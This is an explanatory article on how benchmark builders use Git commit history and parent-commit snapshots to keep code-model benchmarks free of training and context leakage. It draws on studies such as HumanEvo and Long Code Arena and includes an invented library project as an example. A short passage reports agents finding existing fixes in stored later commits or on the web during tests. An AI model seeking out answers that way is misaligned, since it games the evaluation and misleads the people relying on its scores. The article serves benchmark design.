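# Temporal splits from version-control history as a guard against data leakage in code-model benchmarks

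## What counts as leakage in a code benchmark?

Leakage is a code model's access to the answers to a benchmark's tasks, which can let it score well without being able to solve them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common method of scoring. The tasks usually come from open-source projects, which publish both their current code and the history of changes to it. This gives benchmark builders realistic tasks with known answers, but it also makes the answers public. When researchers build benchmarks, they use temporal splits, which rely on time or the order of changes in a project's history to decide which code may serve as a test and which code the model may have had access to beforehand.

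### Completion and issue repair

A code model is a language model that writes or edits computer programs. In completion, it fills in a missing line or function. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Koul and colleagues, 2025) lists four things the model typically receives when the gap is the body of a function: the code above the gap, the code below it, the function's name and inputs with a short description of its purpose, and snippets that a search program retrieves from other files. The missing code is the target, and the other project material the model receives is the context. Some benchmarks score the result by running tests on it. Others compare its text with the original code. The strictest comparison is exact match, the share of predictions identical to the original, ignoring spaces at either end.

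In issue repair, the model receives a bug report or feature request and must change the project until its tests pass. It usually works as an agent, searching files, running commands and making edits over many steps. The standard example, SWE-bench, consists of real GitHub issues that models must resolve on old versions of the projects (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation*). The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks whose first generated answer passes the tests.

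*Long Code Arena*, a suite of project-wide tasks by Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues (2024), reports that the older benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, for years the two most popular, require a model to read fewer than 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and write a function of usually no more than 100. Programmers rarely work on such isolated problems. They call functions that colleagues defined in other files, and Liu, Xu and McAuley (2023) built *RepoBench* because single-file tests left this out. Newer benchmarks therefore use whole repositories, which contain a project's files and their recorded history. This created a new difficulty because, unlike a self-contained exercise, a function in a live project may have hundreds of surrounding files that could give its answer away.

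### Commits, branches and cutoffs

Most of these projects record their history with a program called Git. Its basic unit is the commit, a recorded change to a repository, with its author, its dates and a link to each parent commit, meaning a commit on which it directly builds. For instance, version 2.29.2 of Git is a commit by the project's maintainer, Junio C Hamano, and its parent is the commit whose identifier begins with a94bce6.

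Each Git commit points to a complete listing of the project's files at that moment, and Git works out the difference from the parent commit only on request, as GitHub explains in *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020). A benchmark builder can therefore restore a repository snapshot, meaning all the files of a project as they stood at one commit. In *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026), Sun, Yu and colleagues count 6,525 files in the snapshot of React, a library for building web pages, at its last commit of 17 December 2025.

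A branch is a movable name that points to a commit. In many projects, a branch called "main" points to the newest accepted commit and moves forward whenever developers add another. Developers often prepare a change on their own branch and then open a pull request to ask the maintainers to merge it.

Git computes a commit's identifier from the commit's contents, which include the parent commit's identifier. A parent must therefore exist before its child, whatever their recorded dates.

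A training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, no data entered the model's training. Developers label these dates differently. OpenAI's model page *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a "knowledge cutoff" of 16 February 2026, while Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5* lists a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately, both January 2026.

### Three routes for the answer

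Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by the remedy each one defeats and by whether the information arrives through training or during the test. For code, it helps to divide leaks during the test into future context leakage, where the benchmark unintentionally supplies revealing files, and run-time retrieval, where an agent seeks out the answer. Together with training exposure, this gives three routes.

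Training exposure means that the target, or a near copy of it, was in the model's training data. The answer is then in the model's weights before the test starts, and changing the project's files cannot remove it. The remedy is to choose target code that did not exist at the training cutoff or that nobody published. Keeping the list of tasks secret does not help if the tasks come from public commits. Angulo and colleagues make the more general point that a private test set fails when its source material is public.

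There is good evidence that leakage by this route occurs in practice. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of issue-repair tasks, without access to the repositories. Human experts split each issue description into small pieces and showed them to the model round by round, from broad to specific. After each round, they checked whether the model had produced details of the task that the prompt did not yet contain. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled material from the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The second figure matters more for a benchmark score, since a model may recognise an issue without being able to reproduce its fix.

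In future context leakage, the context contains code written after the target, such as its callers or tests. The project's own files then contain the answer or strong hints of it. This happens when the benchmark builder assembles the context from too late a version of the project. *HumanEvo* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The target was a function that a developer committed on 23 January 2019. To help the model write it, a search program looked for similar code in the latest version of Django and returned a function from 2 September 2022, more than three years after the target. The model produced correct code with this help. Taking the context from the target's parent commit prevents this leakage for every model, whatever its training data.

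Run-time retrieval happens when an agent finds the existing answer during the test, in stored history or on the web. Setting the files back to the right commit does not prevent it, because the repository may still store later commits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that this was true of the public test environments of SWE-Bench-Pro, another issue-repair benchmark. The remedy is to remove the later history and block web access, since *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) treats both as ways to reach the same existing fix and finds that blocking only one is insufficient. Angulo and colleagues add that such a leak is a property of a particular run, not of the benchmark, so a benchmark's publishers cannot rule it out for later users.

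### Why deleting the target is not enough

Many benchmarks created completion tasks by downloading the current version of a project, removing one function and asking the model to write it again. Ma and colleagues illustrate the flaw with a function called "save". The benchmark removes the definition of "save" but leaves a second file that calls it. From the call, a model can infer what inputs the function takes, in what order, and often what the calling code expects back. A test reveals more because it pairs particular inputs with the correct results, and Ma and colleagues saw search programs retrieve the tests that the benchmark used for scoring. A developer writing "save" for the first time would normally have had none of this information, because code that calls a function does not usually exist before the function does.

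The latest version of a repository can also put the model at a disadvantage. In another Django example from Zheng and colleagues, the repository contained code closely resembling the target function when the developer wrote it in January 2015, and a programmer could have used that code as a pattern. It was later deleted, so a model working from the latest version didn't have it and got the function wrong. Going back to the parent commit therefore removes some help and restores other help. In HumanEvo, the net effect of using the latest version was to inflate the scores of all seven models tested.

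### Why a random split fails

Much of the older research on code models faced a different form of leakage. Researchers trained small models themselves, so they chose both the training set and the test set. They commonly pooled samples from many projects, shuffled them and divided them at random. This works if the samples are independent, but files from the same project share names, helper functions and habits of style, and often contain outright copies. *code2seq* (2018), on a model that suggests names for functions, attributes the easiness of an earlier dataset to its division by file, which let method names "leak" from one file to the next. A random split can also let a model learn from a project's later code before being tested on its earlier code, which *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of automated searches for security flaws, likens to letting models "time travel".

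Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, measured how the choice of training data affects the scores of models that write comments for Java code. They trained each model twice, once on functions and comments picked at random from within every project regardless of date, and once only on those from before 2019. They then tested both versions on the same comments from 2020. The best model reproduced the developer's comment exactly in 52.3% of cases when trained on the random selection and in 44.2% when trained only on the earlier data. They had removed exact duplicates and made the training sets equal in size, so neither factor explains the gap. Of the 18 earlier papers they reviewed, 15 had used the random method and none had split by time.

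One could instead split by project, so that no project appears in both training and test. That prevents leakage between files of the same project, but it also withholds information that a real tool would have. In one comparison, the same model's exact-match rate was 45.8% with the time-based split and 1.7% when it trained only on other projects. A developer using a completion tool in an established project wants it to draw on the project's past, and Nie and colleagues consider the time-based split closer to that use.

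Random splits can inflate scores in other tasks too, by an amount that depends on the model and the task. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) tried to predict which lines developers would later remove. Within projects, his model ranked pairs of lines correctly 71% of the time when he split the data by file and 61% after he corrected the split, with 50% being chance. The file split had put lines from the same commit on both sides, and such lines tend to survive or be removed together. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) tested small models that look for security flaws, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and completeness. UniXcoder's score fell from 0.446 on a random split to 0.298 when projects were kept apart and 0.171 when the data was split by time. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B scored almost the same on the random and time splits (0.341 and 0.335) but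 fell to 0.062 when projects were kept apart.

### Two separate promises

Today, only a large model's developer chooses its training data. A benchmark builder can only choose the target code and control the context the model receives. A temporal split can therefore guard against two kinds of leakage, one where the model was trained on the target code and one where the context includes material written after it.

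A temporal split only rules out training on the test data if that data is newer than the model's cutoff, so the protection expires as developers train newer models. JavaVulBench shows this with a fixed test set of 12,139 Java methods, all linked to security flaws that became public from July 2023 onwards. All the methods count as new for the study's older models, which have cutoffs up to February 2023, but 7,194 of them do not for Claude Sonnet 4, which has a cutoff of March 2025.

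The promise about context compares the target with other material in the same project's history, without involving a model. Under Sun and colleagues' March 2026 protocol, a system may use the source files, documentation and commit history that existed at the snapshot date, but not later pull-request descriptions, code changes, review comments, new files or test results. A snapshot that meets this condition today will still meet it in ten years.

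A benchmark can prevent one kind of leakage without preventing the other. HumanEvo restores the repository to its state before each target, so the context contains no later code. But its builders collected pull requests from as far back as September 2014, and a model trained on public code in the 2020s may well have had the finished functions in its training data. The builders rewrote the functions' descriptions partly to reduce this risk, but the code itself is still public. RepoBench uses test projects from after February 2023 to avoid overlap with a widely used training collection. However, Liu and colleagues do not describe restoring the projects to an earlier snapshot, and Ma and colleagues count RepoBench among the benchmarks with future context leakage.

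The same benchmark can guard against leakage through both the task materials and the training data for one model, but only through the task materials for another. In November 2026 Sun and colleagues published what they call a "zero-leakage" test of whether models can tell which files a change will touch. They froze React at 18 December 2025 and the database DragonFly at 1 January 2026, then collected 100 pull requests merged after those dates. They turned each into four prompts of differing detail, for 400 tasks in total, and removed file names and other giveaways. Their checks cover the snapshots, the order of the dates and the wording of the prompts, but not the models' training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, was trained on data up to August 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, so the tasks should have been new to it. GPT-5.6 Sol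 was also tested, but its cutoff is 16 February 2026, so any pull requests merged by then could have been in its training data.

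## How is a temporal split built from a commit history?

A benchmark builder creates a temporal split by taking test code from some of a project's past commits and restoring the files that existed just before each of those commits. Bogomolov and colleagues published nearly every step they used to build the completion task in Long Code Arena. In this task, the model receives the beginning of a Python file and has to write the next line. It can also use the rest of the project, but only as it stood before a developer added that file.

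### From 4,343 repositories to 934 files

Long Code Arena selects GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 commits, 10,000 lines of code, and ten each of contributors, issues and stars (bookmarks by other users). Each repository must also have a commit after 1 June 2023 and a licence that permits reuse, and it can't be a fork (a copy of another repository). These criteria left 4,343 repositories, of which the completion task uses only those written mainly in Python.

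They then searched each project's history for commits dated after 1 January 2022 that added at least one new Python file, and kept the new files that were 200 to 2,000 lines long. For each commit, they checked out the parent commit and saved the project's code, documentation and other text files. Each datapoint pairs one new file with the snapshot from just before it was added. They collected the data in December 2023, so the new files date from 2022 and 2023.

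If a commit edits an existing file, the parent snapshot contains an earlier version of that file, which may be very close to the answer. Using only new files avoids this problem, unless a developer merely moved or renamed an existing one. *Mining File Histories* (Kovalenko, Palomba and Bacchelli, 2018) explains that Git doesn't record renames and has to infer them from the similarity between files. If a builder's search misses a rename, the file looks new, but its old copy is still in the parent snapshot under another name. Bogomolov and colleagues' list of steps includes no check for this.

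The snapshots range from almost empty projects to very large ones, so the builders sorted them by the amount of Python code they contain. They based the limits on CodeLlama, an open model from 2023 that can read about 16,000 tokens at once. At roughly three characters per token, that is 48,000 characters, and each further limit is four times the one before. JetBrains Research's *Long Code Arena (Project-level code completion)*, the page that accompanies the dataset, gives these counts:

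| Class | Characters of Python code in the snapshot | Datapoints | Repositories | Commits | Median number of Python files in the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | under 48,000 | 144 | 46 | 63 | 4 |
| Medium | 48,000 to 192,000 | 224 | 80 | 175 | 34 |
| Large | 192,000 to 768,000 | 270 | 75 | 219 | 84 |
| Huge | over 768,000 | 296 | 75 | 252 | 261 |

Within each class, the builders drew at most five datapoints from any one repository so that a few busy projects would not dominate the scores. They also limited each class to 75 repositories, except the medium class, where they kept all 80. The 934 datapoints therefore come from at most 276 of the original 4,343 repositories.

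### Which lines the model has to write

Testing a model on every line of every file would be slow, and many lines are trivial. The builders therefore chose about 35 lines per file, or 32,803 in total, and labelled each by where the functions and classes it uses are defined. The three most informative labels are:

- **infile**: the line uses something defined in the same file.
- **inproject**: the line uses something defined in the parent snapshot.
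- **committed**: the line uses something defined in another file that the same commit created.

The other labels are "common", for lines with widespread function names such as "main" or "get"; "non-informative", for lines such as comments, imports and very short lines; and "random", for everything else. A line that fits several labels gets the one the builders consider hardest. From hardest to easiest, the order is committed, inproject, infile, common.

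When a line is labeled "inproject", the relevant definition is in the parent snapshot, and the model can use it if the search program finds it. When a line is labeled "committed", the definition is missing from the snapshot, even though the developer may already have written it. Committed lines are most common in small projects, where developers often add several long files at once. They make up 30% of the target lines in the small class and 10% in the huge class.

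In 2024 Bogomolov and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7B with and without the snapshot. Without it, the model's input was only the part of the file above the target line. The snapshot added as many of the project's other Python files as fitted into 16,000 tokens, with preference for files in the same or nearby folders. On "inproject" lines in the medium class, the exact-match rate rose from 32% to 49%. The paper reports this increase of 17 percentage points as a gain of 53%, which is relative to the starting score. On "infile" lines the rate rose from 37% to 43%.

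The definitions in the snapshot can't fully explain the "inproject" gain, because the score on "committed" lines in the large class also rose, from 39% to 55%, although the snapshot lacks the definitions that give these lines their label. Some "committed" lines also use older functions from the project, which the snapshot does contain. The model may also have copied the project's conventions from neighbouring files. Earlier project code helped a 2023 model considerably, but the results don't show exactly how.

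### The procedure in short

The whole construction fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
for each Python repository that passes the filters:
    for each commit in its history:
        if the commit's date is after 1 January 2022:
            snapshot = all files as they stood at the commit's parent
            for each new Python file in the commit:
                if the file has 200 to 2,000 lines:
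                    save (file, snapshot) as a datapoint

sort the datapoints into four classes by the size of the snapshot
in each class, keep at most 5 datapoints per repository
                and about 75 repositories

for each remaining file:
    label its lines and choose about 35 as targets
    for each target:
        give the model the snapshot and the lines above the target
        compare its answer with the original line
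```

An invented project with five commits shows the effect. A small public library keeps its lending software in Git, and each commit adds one file:

1. On 12 October 2021, a developer adds `dates.py`, with a function `days_late` that counts the days since a book was due.
2. On 3 December 2021, she adds `loans.py`, which describes a loan and sets `DAILY_FINE` to 0.20 euros.
3. On 8 March 2022, she adds `fines.py`, with a function `fine_due` that works out what a borrower owes.
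4. On 2 May 2022, she adds `reminders.py`, which calls `fine_due` and puts the amount into an email.
5. On 20 June 2022, she adds `test_fines.py`, which checks that a book returned ten days late costs 2.00 euros.

Suppose that only `fines.py` is longer than 200 lines. The procedure then produces one datapoint, from the third commit, and its snapshot is the project as it stood at the second. Let the target be the line in `fine_due` that multiplies `DAILY_FINE` by the result of `days_late`. This is an "inproject" line, since `days_late` was already in the project. The model would see the following:

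| File | With today's version as context | With the parent snapshot as context |
|---|---|---|
| `dates.py` | yes | yes |
| `loans.py` | yes | yes |
| `fines.py` | only the lines above the target | only the lines above the target |
| `reminders.py` | yes | no |
| `test_fines.py` | yes | no |

Both versions contain the daily rate and the function that counts the days, so a model can solve the task with either. But today's version also contains a test showing that ten days at 0.20 euros cost exactly 2.00. From this, a model can rule out a free period of three days, for instance. The developer had to decide such details herself when she wrote the function. `reminders.py` reveals less, mainly that the result is an amount of money to be shown to the borrower.

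### Reading the clock and following the graph

The procedure uses both commit dates and parent links. The date filter compares each commit's date with a fixed day. In the library project, it excludes the first two commits as sources of test code and admits the other three. The parent checkout uses only the link from the third commit to the second, so it would work the same way if both commits had the wrong year. Git also separates the two operations. According to Git's *Specifying Revisions*, a caret after a commit's name refers to its parent, while the options "since" and "until" select commits by date.

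Each operation guards against a different leak, so a builder needs both. The date filter applies only to targets, so `dates.py` and `loans.py` remain in the context even though they are from 2021. They belong there because the developer had them.

In Long Code Arena, the date filter gives much weaker protection than the parent checkout. Bogomolov and colleagues acknowledge that developers train models on most public code, and they consider completion the task in their collection most prone to memorisation. They argue that the test uses historical versions of files, which the projects may have replaced before anyone collected them for training. This is plausible for code that changes often, but not for a file that has stayed the same since its first commit.

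Nie and colleagues built their "time-segmented" split using dates alone. They restored each of 160 projects to its last commit before 1 January of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Functions already in the 2019 snapshot formed the training set, those that first appeared in the 2020 snapshot formed the tuning set, and those that first appeared in the 2021 snapshot formed the test set. If the same function and comment appeared in several snapshots, they kept only the earliest copy. A function that a developer edited during 2020 therefore counted as new in 2020, even if most of it was older.

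Yearly snapshots were precise enough for their purpose because their models received a single function as input and no other files, so the split had to separate only training data from test data. Yearly snapshots would work badly as context for completion. If the target were `test_fines.py` in the library project, its parent snapshot would contain `fines.py`, the file under test. The last snapshot before 1 January 2022 would not, so the model would have to write tests for a function missing from its context.

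The time-segmented split also changed which model scored higher. Nie and colleagues compared two systems that suggest names for functions, Code2Vec and Code2Seq, on the same set of functions from 2020. When both had trained on earlier code, including code from the same projects, Code2Vec scored 53.9 and Code2Seq 40.6 on a 100-point scale that combines precision and completeness. When both had trained only on other projects, Code2Vec scored 13.0 and Code2Seq 28.8. Code2Vec picks its answer from names it saw in training, which works well if the project has used similar names before. Choosing between these splits therefore also means choosing which ability to reward.

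Nie and colleagues also warn that in some tasks the correct label changes over time. For these tasks, both the code and the labels have to be taken as they stood at the training date. Suppose a model has to predict which commits contain bugs, and developers discover a bug in a 2018 commit only in 2020. A model trained in 2019 should be given that commit labeled as having no known bug.

### Commits with two parents

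In the library project, every commit after the first has exactly one parent. Most real projects also contain merge commits, which combine two branches and have a parent on each. For a merge commit, the instruction to restore "the parent" is ambiguous, and restoring one of the two parents reveals the target.

Suppose the developer had written `fines.py` on her own branch while a colleague added `members.py` to the main branch. A merge commit brings her branch into the main one. Its first parent is the main branch before the merge, with `members.py` but without `fines.py`. Its second parent is the tip of her branch, which already contains `fines.py`. If a builder compares the merge with its first parent, `fines.py` appears to be a new file. If the builder then takes the snapshot from the second parent, the model receives the complete answer as context.

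Git keeps a merge commit's parents in a fixed order, so a builder can avoid this mistake by always using the first parent. Kovalenko and colleagues describe this approach as a first-parent traversal, in which the builder stays on the main branch and treats each merge as one large change. They also describe a full traversal, in which the builder visits the commits on every branch. For a benchmark, a full traversal would normally skip the merges and take each new file from the commit that first added it, which usually has one parent.

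Both methods keep the target out of the context, but they produce different snapshots. With a full traversal, the context for `fines.py` includes the developer's earlier work on her branch but not her colleague's `members.py`, so it is closer to what she had on her screen. A first-parent traversal includes `members.py` but leaves out her earlier work, so the context is closer to what the project had accepted.

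The choice also affects which changes a builder finds. In a 12-commit example from Kovalenko and colleagues, a first-parent traversal visits only eight commits. They compared the two methods on more than 1,400 repositories and over two million files, and the file histories consistently differed, by an amount that varied by project. Using the full histories only modestly improved the results of programs that recommend code reviewers, suggest related changes or predict bugs. They did not study language-model benchmarks, so the effect on those scores is unknown.

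A builder may make this choice without noticing, because Git's log command lists no file changes for merge commits by default. A search of the log for new files therefore skips merges. With the first-parent option, the command shows everything the merge brought into the branch. Bogomolov and colleagues write only that they restored "the respective parent commit", so it is unclear how they treated merges.

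### Building tasks from pull requests

HumanEvo uses the same principle but takes its tasks from pull requests and scores answers by running tests. Zheng and colleagues selected 30 projects from the 5,000 most downloaded Python libraries and the 200 Java projects with the most stars on GitHub. They collected more than 10,000 pull requests from these 30 projects and kept only those that the maintainers had accepted and that added both a new function and tests covering it.

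They then checked the tests by running them. For each pull request, they restored the project to its earlier state, added only the request's tests, and ran them. A test of the new function should fail at this stage because the function does not exist yet. They then added the rest of the request's code and ran the tests again, discarding the request if no test changed from failing to passing. This left 400 pull requests, 200 in Python and 200 in Java, and they chose one function from each by hand. Because a test may start to pass due to some other part of the pull request, they also reviewed by hand whether the tests covered the chosen function.

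Each task has a "base commit", defined as the last commit on the branch before the target function appears. One task comes from version 5.1 of Astropy, an astronomy library, and asks for a function that finds the "non-flat" counterpart of a cosmological model. Six experienced programmers wrote a short and a detailed description of every function because the original descriptions varied greatly in quality and some were missing.

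HumanEvo also filters by date, but for a different reason. Zheng and colleagues set a starting date because many older versions of the projects were hard to run, and the date for Python is a year later than the one for Java. A date filter therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark's builders meant to keep the tasks out of training data.

Scoring by tests accepts any correct solution, whereas exact match rejects a line that does the same thing in different words. But tests require a working copy of the old project, and Git stores only the project's own files. The libraries it depends on have since changed, so Zheng and colleagues had to work out by hand which versions each task needed. Such tasks can also break quickly. In another Long Code Arena task, models have to repair failed builds, which are automatic runs that check whether a project still works. Bogomolov and colleagues had 144 working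 examples, but only 77 still behaved as expected when rerun six months later. The causes included newer library versions, connection problems, and missing remote files or certificates. Exact match avoids this problem because nobody has to run the code.

### Several snapshots of the same project

*Challenge on Optimization of Context Collection for Code Completion* (Ustalov, Bezzubov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that JetBrains and Mistral AI held in 2025, based on Long Code Arena's approach. Participants wrote programs that choose which parts of a project to show to three given models. The organisers scored the models' completions with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a completion shares with the original code. Unlike exact match, chrF gives partial credit for a nearly correct answer.

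The organisers collected new data in Python and Kotlin. The gaps span several lines, and the model sees the code above and below them, whereas Long Code Arena shows only the code above. Showing both is closer to how programmers edit existing files, but the lines below a gap may be as new as the missing ones. The parent snapshot excludes later code from other files, but not from the file that the model is completing.

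The data consisted of 1,764 gaps from 102 repositories. The organisers divided them into a practice set, a public set for the open leaderboard, and a private set that decided the winners:

| | Practice | Public | Private | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 47 | 247 | 394 | 688 |
| Kotlin | 30 | 400 | 646 | 1,076 |

No repository appears in more than one set. In the final round, the organisers ran the participants' programs offline so that nobody could look up the answers.

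Even so, answers may have leaked between snapshots. The 1,764 gaps come from 1,176 snapshots, an average of more than eleven snapshots per repository. A snapshot doesn't contain the answer to its own gap, but a later snapshot of the same project may. Two teams built their search index from all the available snapshots, so their programs could have found the answer to one task in the context of another. Ustalov and colleagues call this a threat to validity that still needs investigation.

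These two teams took the first two places in both languages. In Python they scored 0.734 and 0.725 in the final round, compared with 0.644 for the third team and 0.610 for the organisers' best simple method. In Kotlin they scored 0.748 and 0.731, and the next team scored 0.660. We would expect a gap like this if the answers had leaked, but it doesn't prove a leak, because the two teams also used different search methods from the others. A rerun with a separate index for each task, built only from that task's own snapshot, would show whether leakage caused the gap. Any benchmark that takes several tasks from one project needs this separation.

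### The same traversal for training data

A commit history can also supply training examples for completing a new file from the project's earlier state. Sapronov and Glukhov (2025) used Long Code Arena's traversal to build such examples in *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*. From 1,640 Python repositories, they obtained 160,801 commits and 361,052 new files. The new files contain 1.7 billion characters, while the snapshots contain 4.8 trillion because each commit comes with a copy of the whole project. Successive copies are largely identical.

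They used part of this material to train OpenCoder, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to read 16,384 tokens at once instead of 4,096. They then tested it on Long Code Arena's large class. On "inproject" lines, the trained model's exact-match rate was 26.2% with only the file as context and 48.8% with files from nearby folders added. CodeLlama-7B had scored 29% and 44% on the same class in 2024, so OpenCoder gained more from the project files despite being less than a quarter of the size. A version trained on single files, with no project context, still reached 45.2%. Sapronov and Glukhov conclude that most of the gain came from adapting the model to longer inputs.

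The researchers tested on Long Code Arena, so they excluded every repository in its completion task from the training data to keep the answers out. Their only date limit excluded commits from before 2010, so the model could train on code from one project that was newer than the test code from another. This is reasonable for their experiment because a newer file from an unrelated project is unlikely to contain the answer, and they wanted to know whether the model can use a project it has not trained on.

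Their method has two gaps, however. It does not catch test code copied into another repository, because the researchers looked for duplicates only by file name and repository. It also covers only the additional training. OpenCoder had already been trained on a large collection of public code, and excluding repositories afterwards cannot undo that.

Sapronov and Glukhov also trained some versions with the answer placed in the context. For one of them, they cut the file that the model had to complete into five pieces and scattered these among the project's other files. This version completed 82.9% of "inproject" lines correctly when tested with the same kind of context, and 46.1% with ordinary context. Another version, trained and tested with 15% of the tokens in the context replaced at random, still scored 65.5%. These are extreme cases, since the models were trained with the answer in the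 context and later files in a real project seldom repeat the target word for word.

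## How much do files written later give away?

Files written after a function rarely contain a copy of it, but they often reveal its name, its arguments and its purpose. Two studies measured how much this raises scores by giving models the same tasks with and without the later code. Zheng and colleagues compared each project's latest version with the version from just before the target function was added. Ma and colleagues started from repositories that already contained the target function and had an agent remove the later code. In both studies, models without the later code lost between about a tenth and well over half of the tasks they had solved with it.

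### What a deleted function leaves behind

In the "save" example, the leftover call is only one of several traces. The example has two short Python files: one defines the functions `compute` and `save`, and the other imports both and runs them. After the definition of `save` is gone, the following remains:

| What remains | What a model can infer |
|---|---|
| `__all__ = ["compute", "save"]`, the list of names that the file offers to other files | The file should define something called `save`. |
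| An import of `save` in the second file | Other code uses it under that name. |
| The comment "saving to disk" | It writes something to a file. |
| The call `save(y)` | It accepts a single argument, here the result of `compute`, and the caller ignores anything it returns. |
| The message "saved", printed after the call | The caller doesn't check whether it worked. |

A simple program could find and delete the call, but the import and the printed message would still point to the function. If the call was the only statement under a condition, deleting it also leaves the condition with an empty body, and the condition's wording suggests what is missing.

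Files in real projects give away more detail. Ma and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts, where the target is a function called `color_palette`. Another file in the library calls it several times, once with only the number of colours and once with the palette name "husl" and a number. These calls show that the palette is optional and that a caller can choose one by name. A benchmark builder who deletes only the target would leave that file unchanged.

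How much new information later files give the model depends on the task. In function completion, the prompt usually names and describes the function, so an export list or an import adds almost nothing. Calls and tests can still help because they settle details the description leaves open, as the test for the ten-day fine does in the library project. If an agent prepares the context before anyone has asked for the function, even the function's name is valuable.

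### The same tasks with two versions of the project

Zheng and colleagues gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 all 400 HumanEvo tasks, once with context from the latest version of the project and once with context from the version before the target. They used two ways of selecting the context, a search for similar code and static analysis, which examines code without running it, for example to trace which definitions it depends on.

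GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 34.5% to 26.5% on the Python tasks when the later code was gone, and from 20.5% to 14.5% on the Java tasks. Across all the models, Zheng and colleagues report inflation of between 10.0% and 61.1%. These percentages are easy to misread because they take the inflated score as the base. If L is the score with the latest version and P the score with the earlier one, the reported figure is the fall, (L − P) / L. A reader who wants to know by how much the latest version overstates the model's ability needs (L − P) / P, which is always larger:

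| Result | Latest version | Earlier version | Fall from the inflated score | Overstatement of the clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Python | 34.5% | 26.5% | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-4, Java | 20.5% | 14.5% | 29% | 41% |
| Smallest reported effect | | | 10.0% | 11% |
| Largest reported effect | | | 61.1% | 157% |

In the most extreme case, the score with the latest version was more than two and a half times the clean score. But a large percentage change can come from a small number of tasks. With 200 tasks per language, a fall of 61.1% could mean a model went from 18 solved tasks to 7.

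GPT-4 solved 15 Python tasks with the latest version that it failed with the earlier one, and none the other way round. (The percentages above imply a difference of 16 tasks, but one task doesn't affect the argument.) If the version made no difference, each changed result would be equally likely to go in either direction. All 15 would then go in the same direction about once in 16,000 trials, so chance is not a plausible explanation for GPT-4's results.

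The evidence for some weaker models is much thinner. CodeLlama-7B solved eight Java tasks only with the latest version and three only with the earlier one. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 23% of the time. All seven models' scores moved in the same direction, which is more convincing than this one result. However, the models faced the same tasks, so their results are not seven independent tests.

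The size of the effect also varied with how the target function depends on other code in the project. Zheng and colleagues found an average fall of 14.0% at one level of dependency and 30.9% at another. A benchmark's average therefore partly reflects its mix of functions, so a builder with a different mix can't correct an inflated score by subtracting HumanEvo's average.

### Leaked hints or a more finished project?

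The gap grew as Zheng and colleagues took the context from later and later versions. If later code gives answers away, the gap should grow like this, because a useful function gains callers over time. But projects also grow in ways unrelated to the target. They gain helper functions, documentation and examples of their own conventions, so a search for similar code has more candidates.

The difficulty is that a function written much later, like the Django one the search program found in HumanEvo, can be a good pattern for the answer without calling or mentioning the target.

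The right remedy depends on whether the gap comes mostly from later callers and tests or from the project's general growth. If callers and tests cause most of it, a benchmark builder could delete them and keep the rest of the current project, but if general growth does, the builder has to restore the old version. The distinction doesn't matter for estimating how well a model would have done at the time, because the developer had neither the later callers nor the later patterns.

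HumanEvo's comparison can't separate these explanations, because going back to the earlier version removes both the callers and the general growth. However, developers added every HumanEvo target together with its tests, so even the first version after the target includes them. Unless developers later extended those tests considerably, the further widening of the gap must come mainly from code other than tests.

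A later copy of the target itself could also inflate results. A builder who uses the latest version has to delete the target from it before searching for context. Deleting the function at its original location isn't enough if developers have since moved it to another file, renamed it, or kept an old version beside a new one. The search could then return the answer itself, and the resulting gain would not measure how revealing callers are. A builder can reduce this risk by comparing every retrieved snippet with the body of the target, since a search by name would miss a renamed copy.

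### Useful code that has since disappeared

The latest version can also make a task harder. In the Django example, developers had deleted the code that would have served as a pattern. Zheng and colleagues call this "useful context missing".

Suppose that in 2024 the library project's developer deletes `dates.py` and moves the calculation into `loans.py` under a new name. The target line from March 2022 still calls `days_late`. A model given today's version as context can't find a function of that name, so it would have to guess the name if the benchmark requires an exact match. If the benchmark runs tests instead, the outcome depends on the environment and on the model's answer, which could pass by calculating the number of days without calling `days_late`.

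The task-by-task counts give a rough idea of the size of this error. When a model solved a task only with the earlier version, the latest version may have lacked something useful. This happened on no Python tasks for GPT-4 and on three of 200 Java tasks for CodeLlama-7B. CodeLlama-7B also solved eight Java tasks only with the latest version, for a net gain of five. The published scores show only the net difference, so they can understate how often later code helped.

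These counts are imperfect too. A larger repository contains more irrelevant code, so a search program may return a worse snippet simply because it has more to choose from. Some of CodeLlama-7B's three losses could have happened this way, with the useful code still in the repository.

### Editing the later code out

Ma and colleagues needed repositories without the target because their system, SpecAgent, prepares context in the background before a programmer starts a new function, so the programmer doesn't have to wait for a search. An agent reads the file and explores the rest of the repository, then stores 12 short notes. Nine contain useful material from other files, and three contain guesses at functions the programmer might add next. When the programmer begins a function, a smaller model completes it using these notes. If the repository already contained calls to the new function, the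 agent could work out from them what to write, which would be impossible in real use.

HumanEvo would have suited this purpose, but the researchers could not set up its test environment. They instead modified REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 function-completion problems from 11 popular open-source projects. For each problem, they created an artificial earlier state of the repository:

1. A parser, which analyses the structure of code, lists the places that appear to call the target.
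2. An agent deletes the target and its callers, cleans up the imports, and rewrites the surrounding code so that it still makes sense.
3. A program checks the syntax, and a second agent scores the removal from 0 to 5.
4. If the score is below 4, the removal agent tries again.

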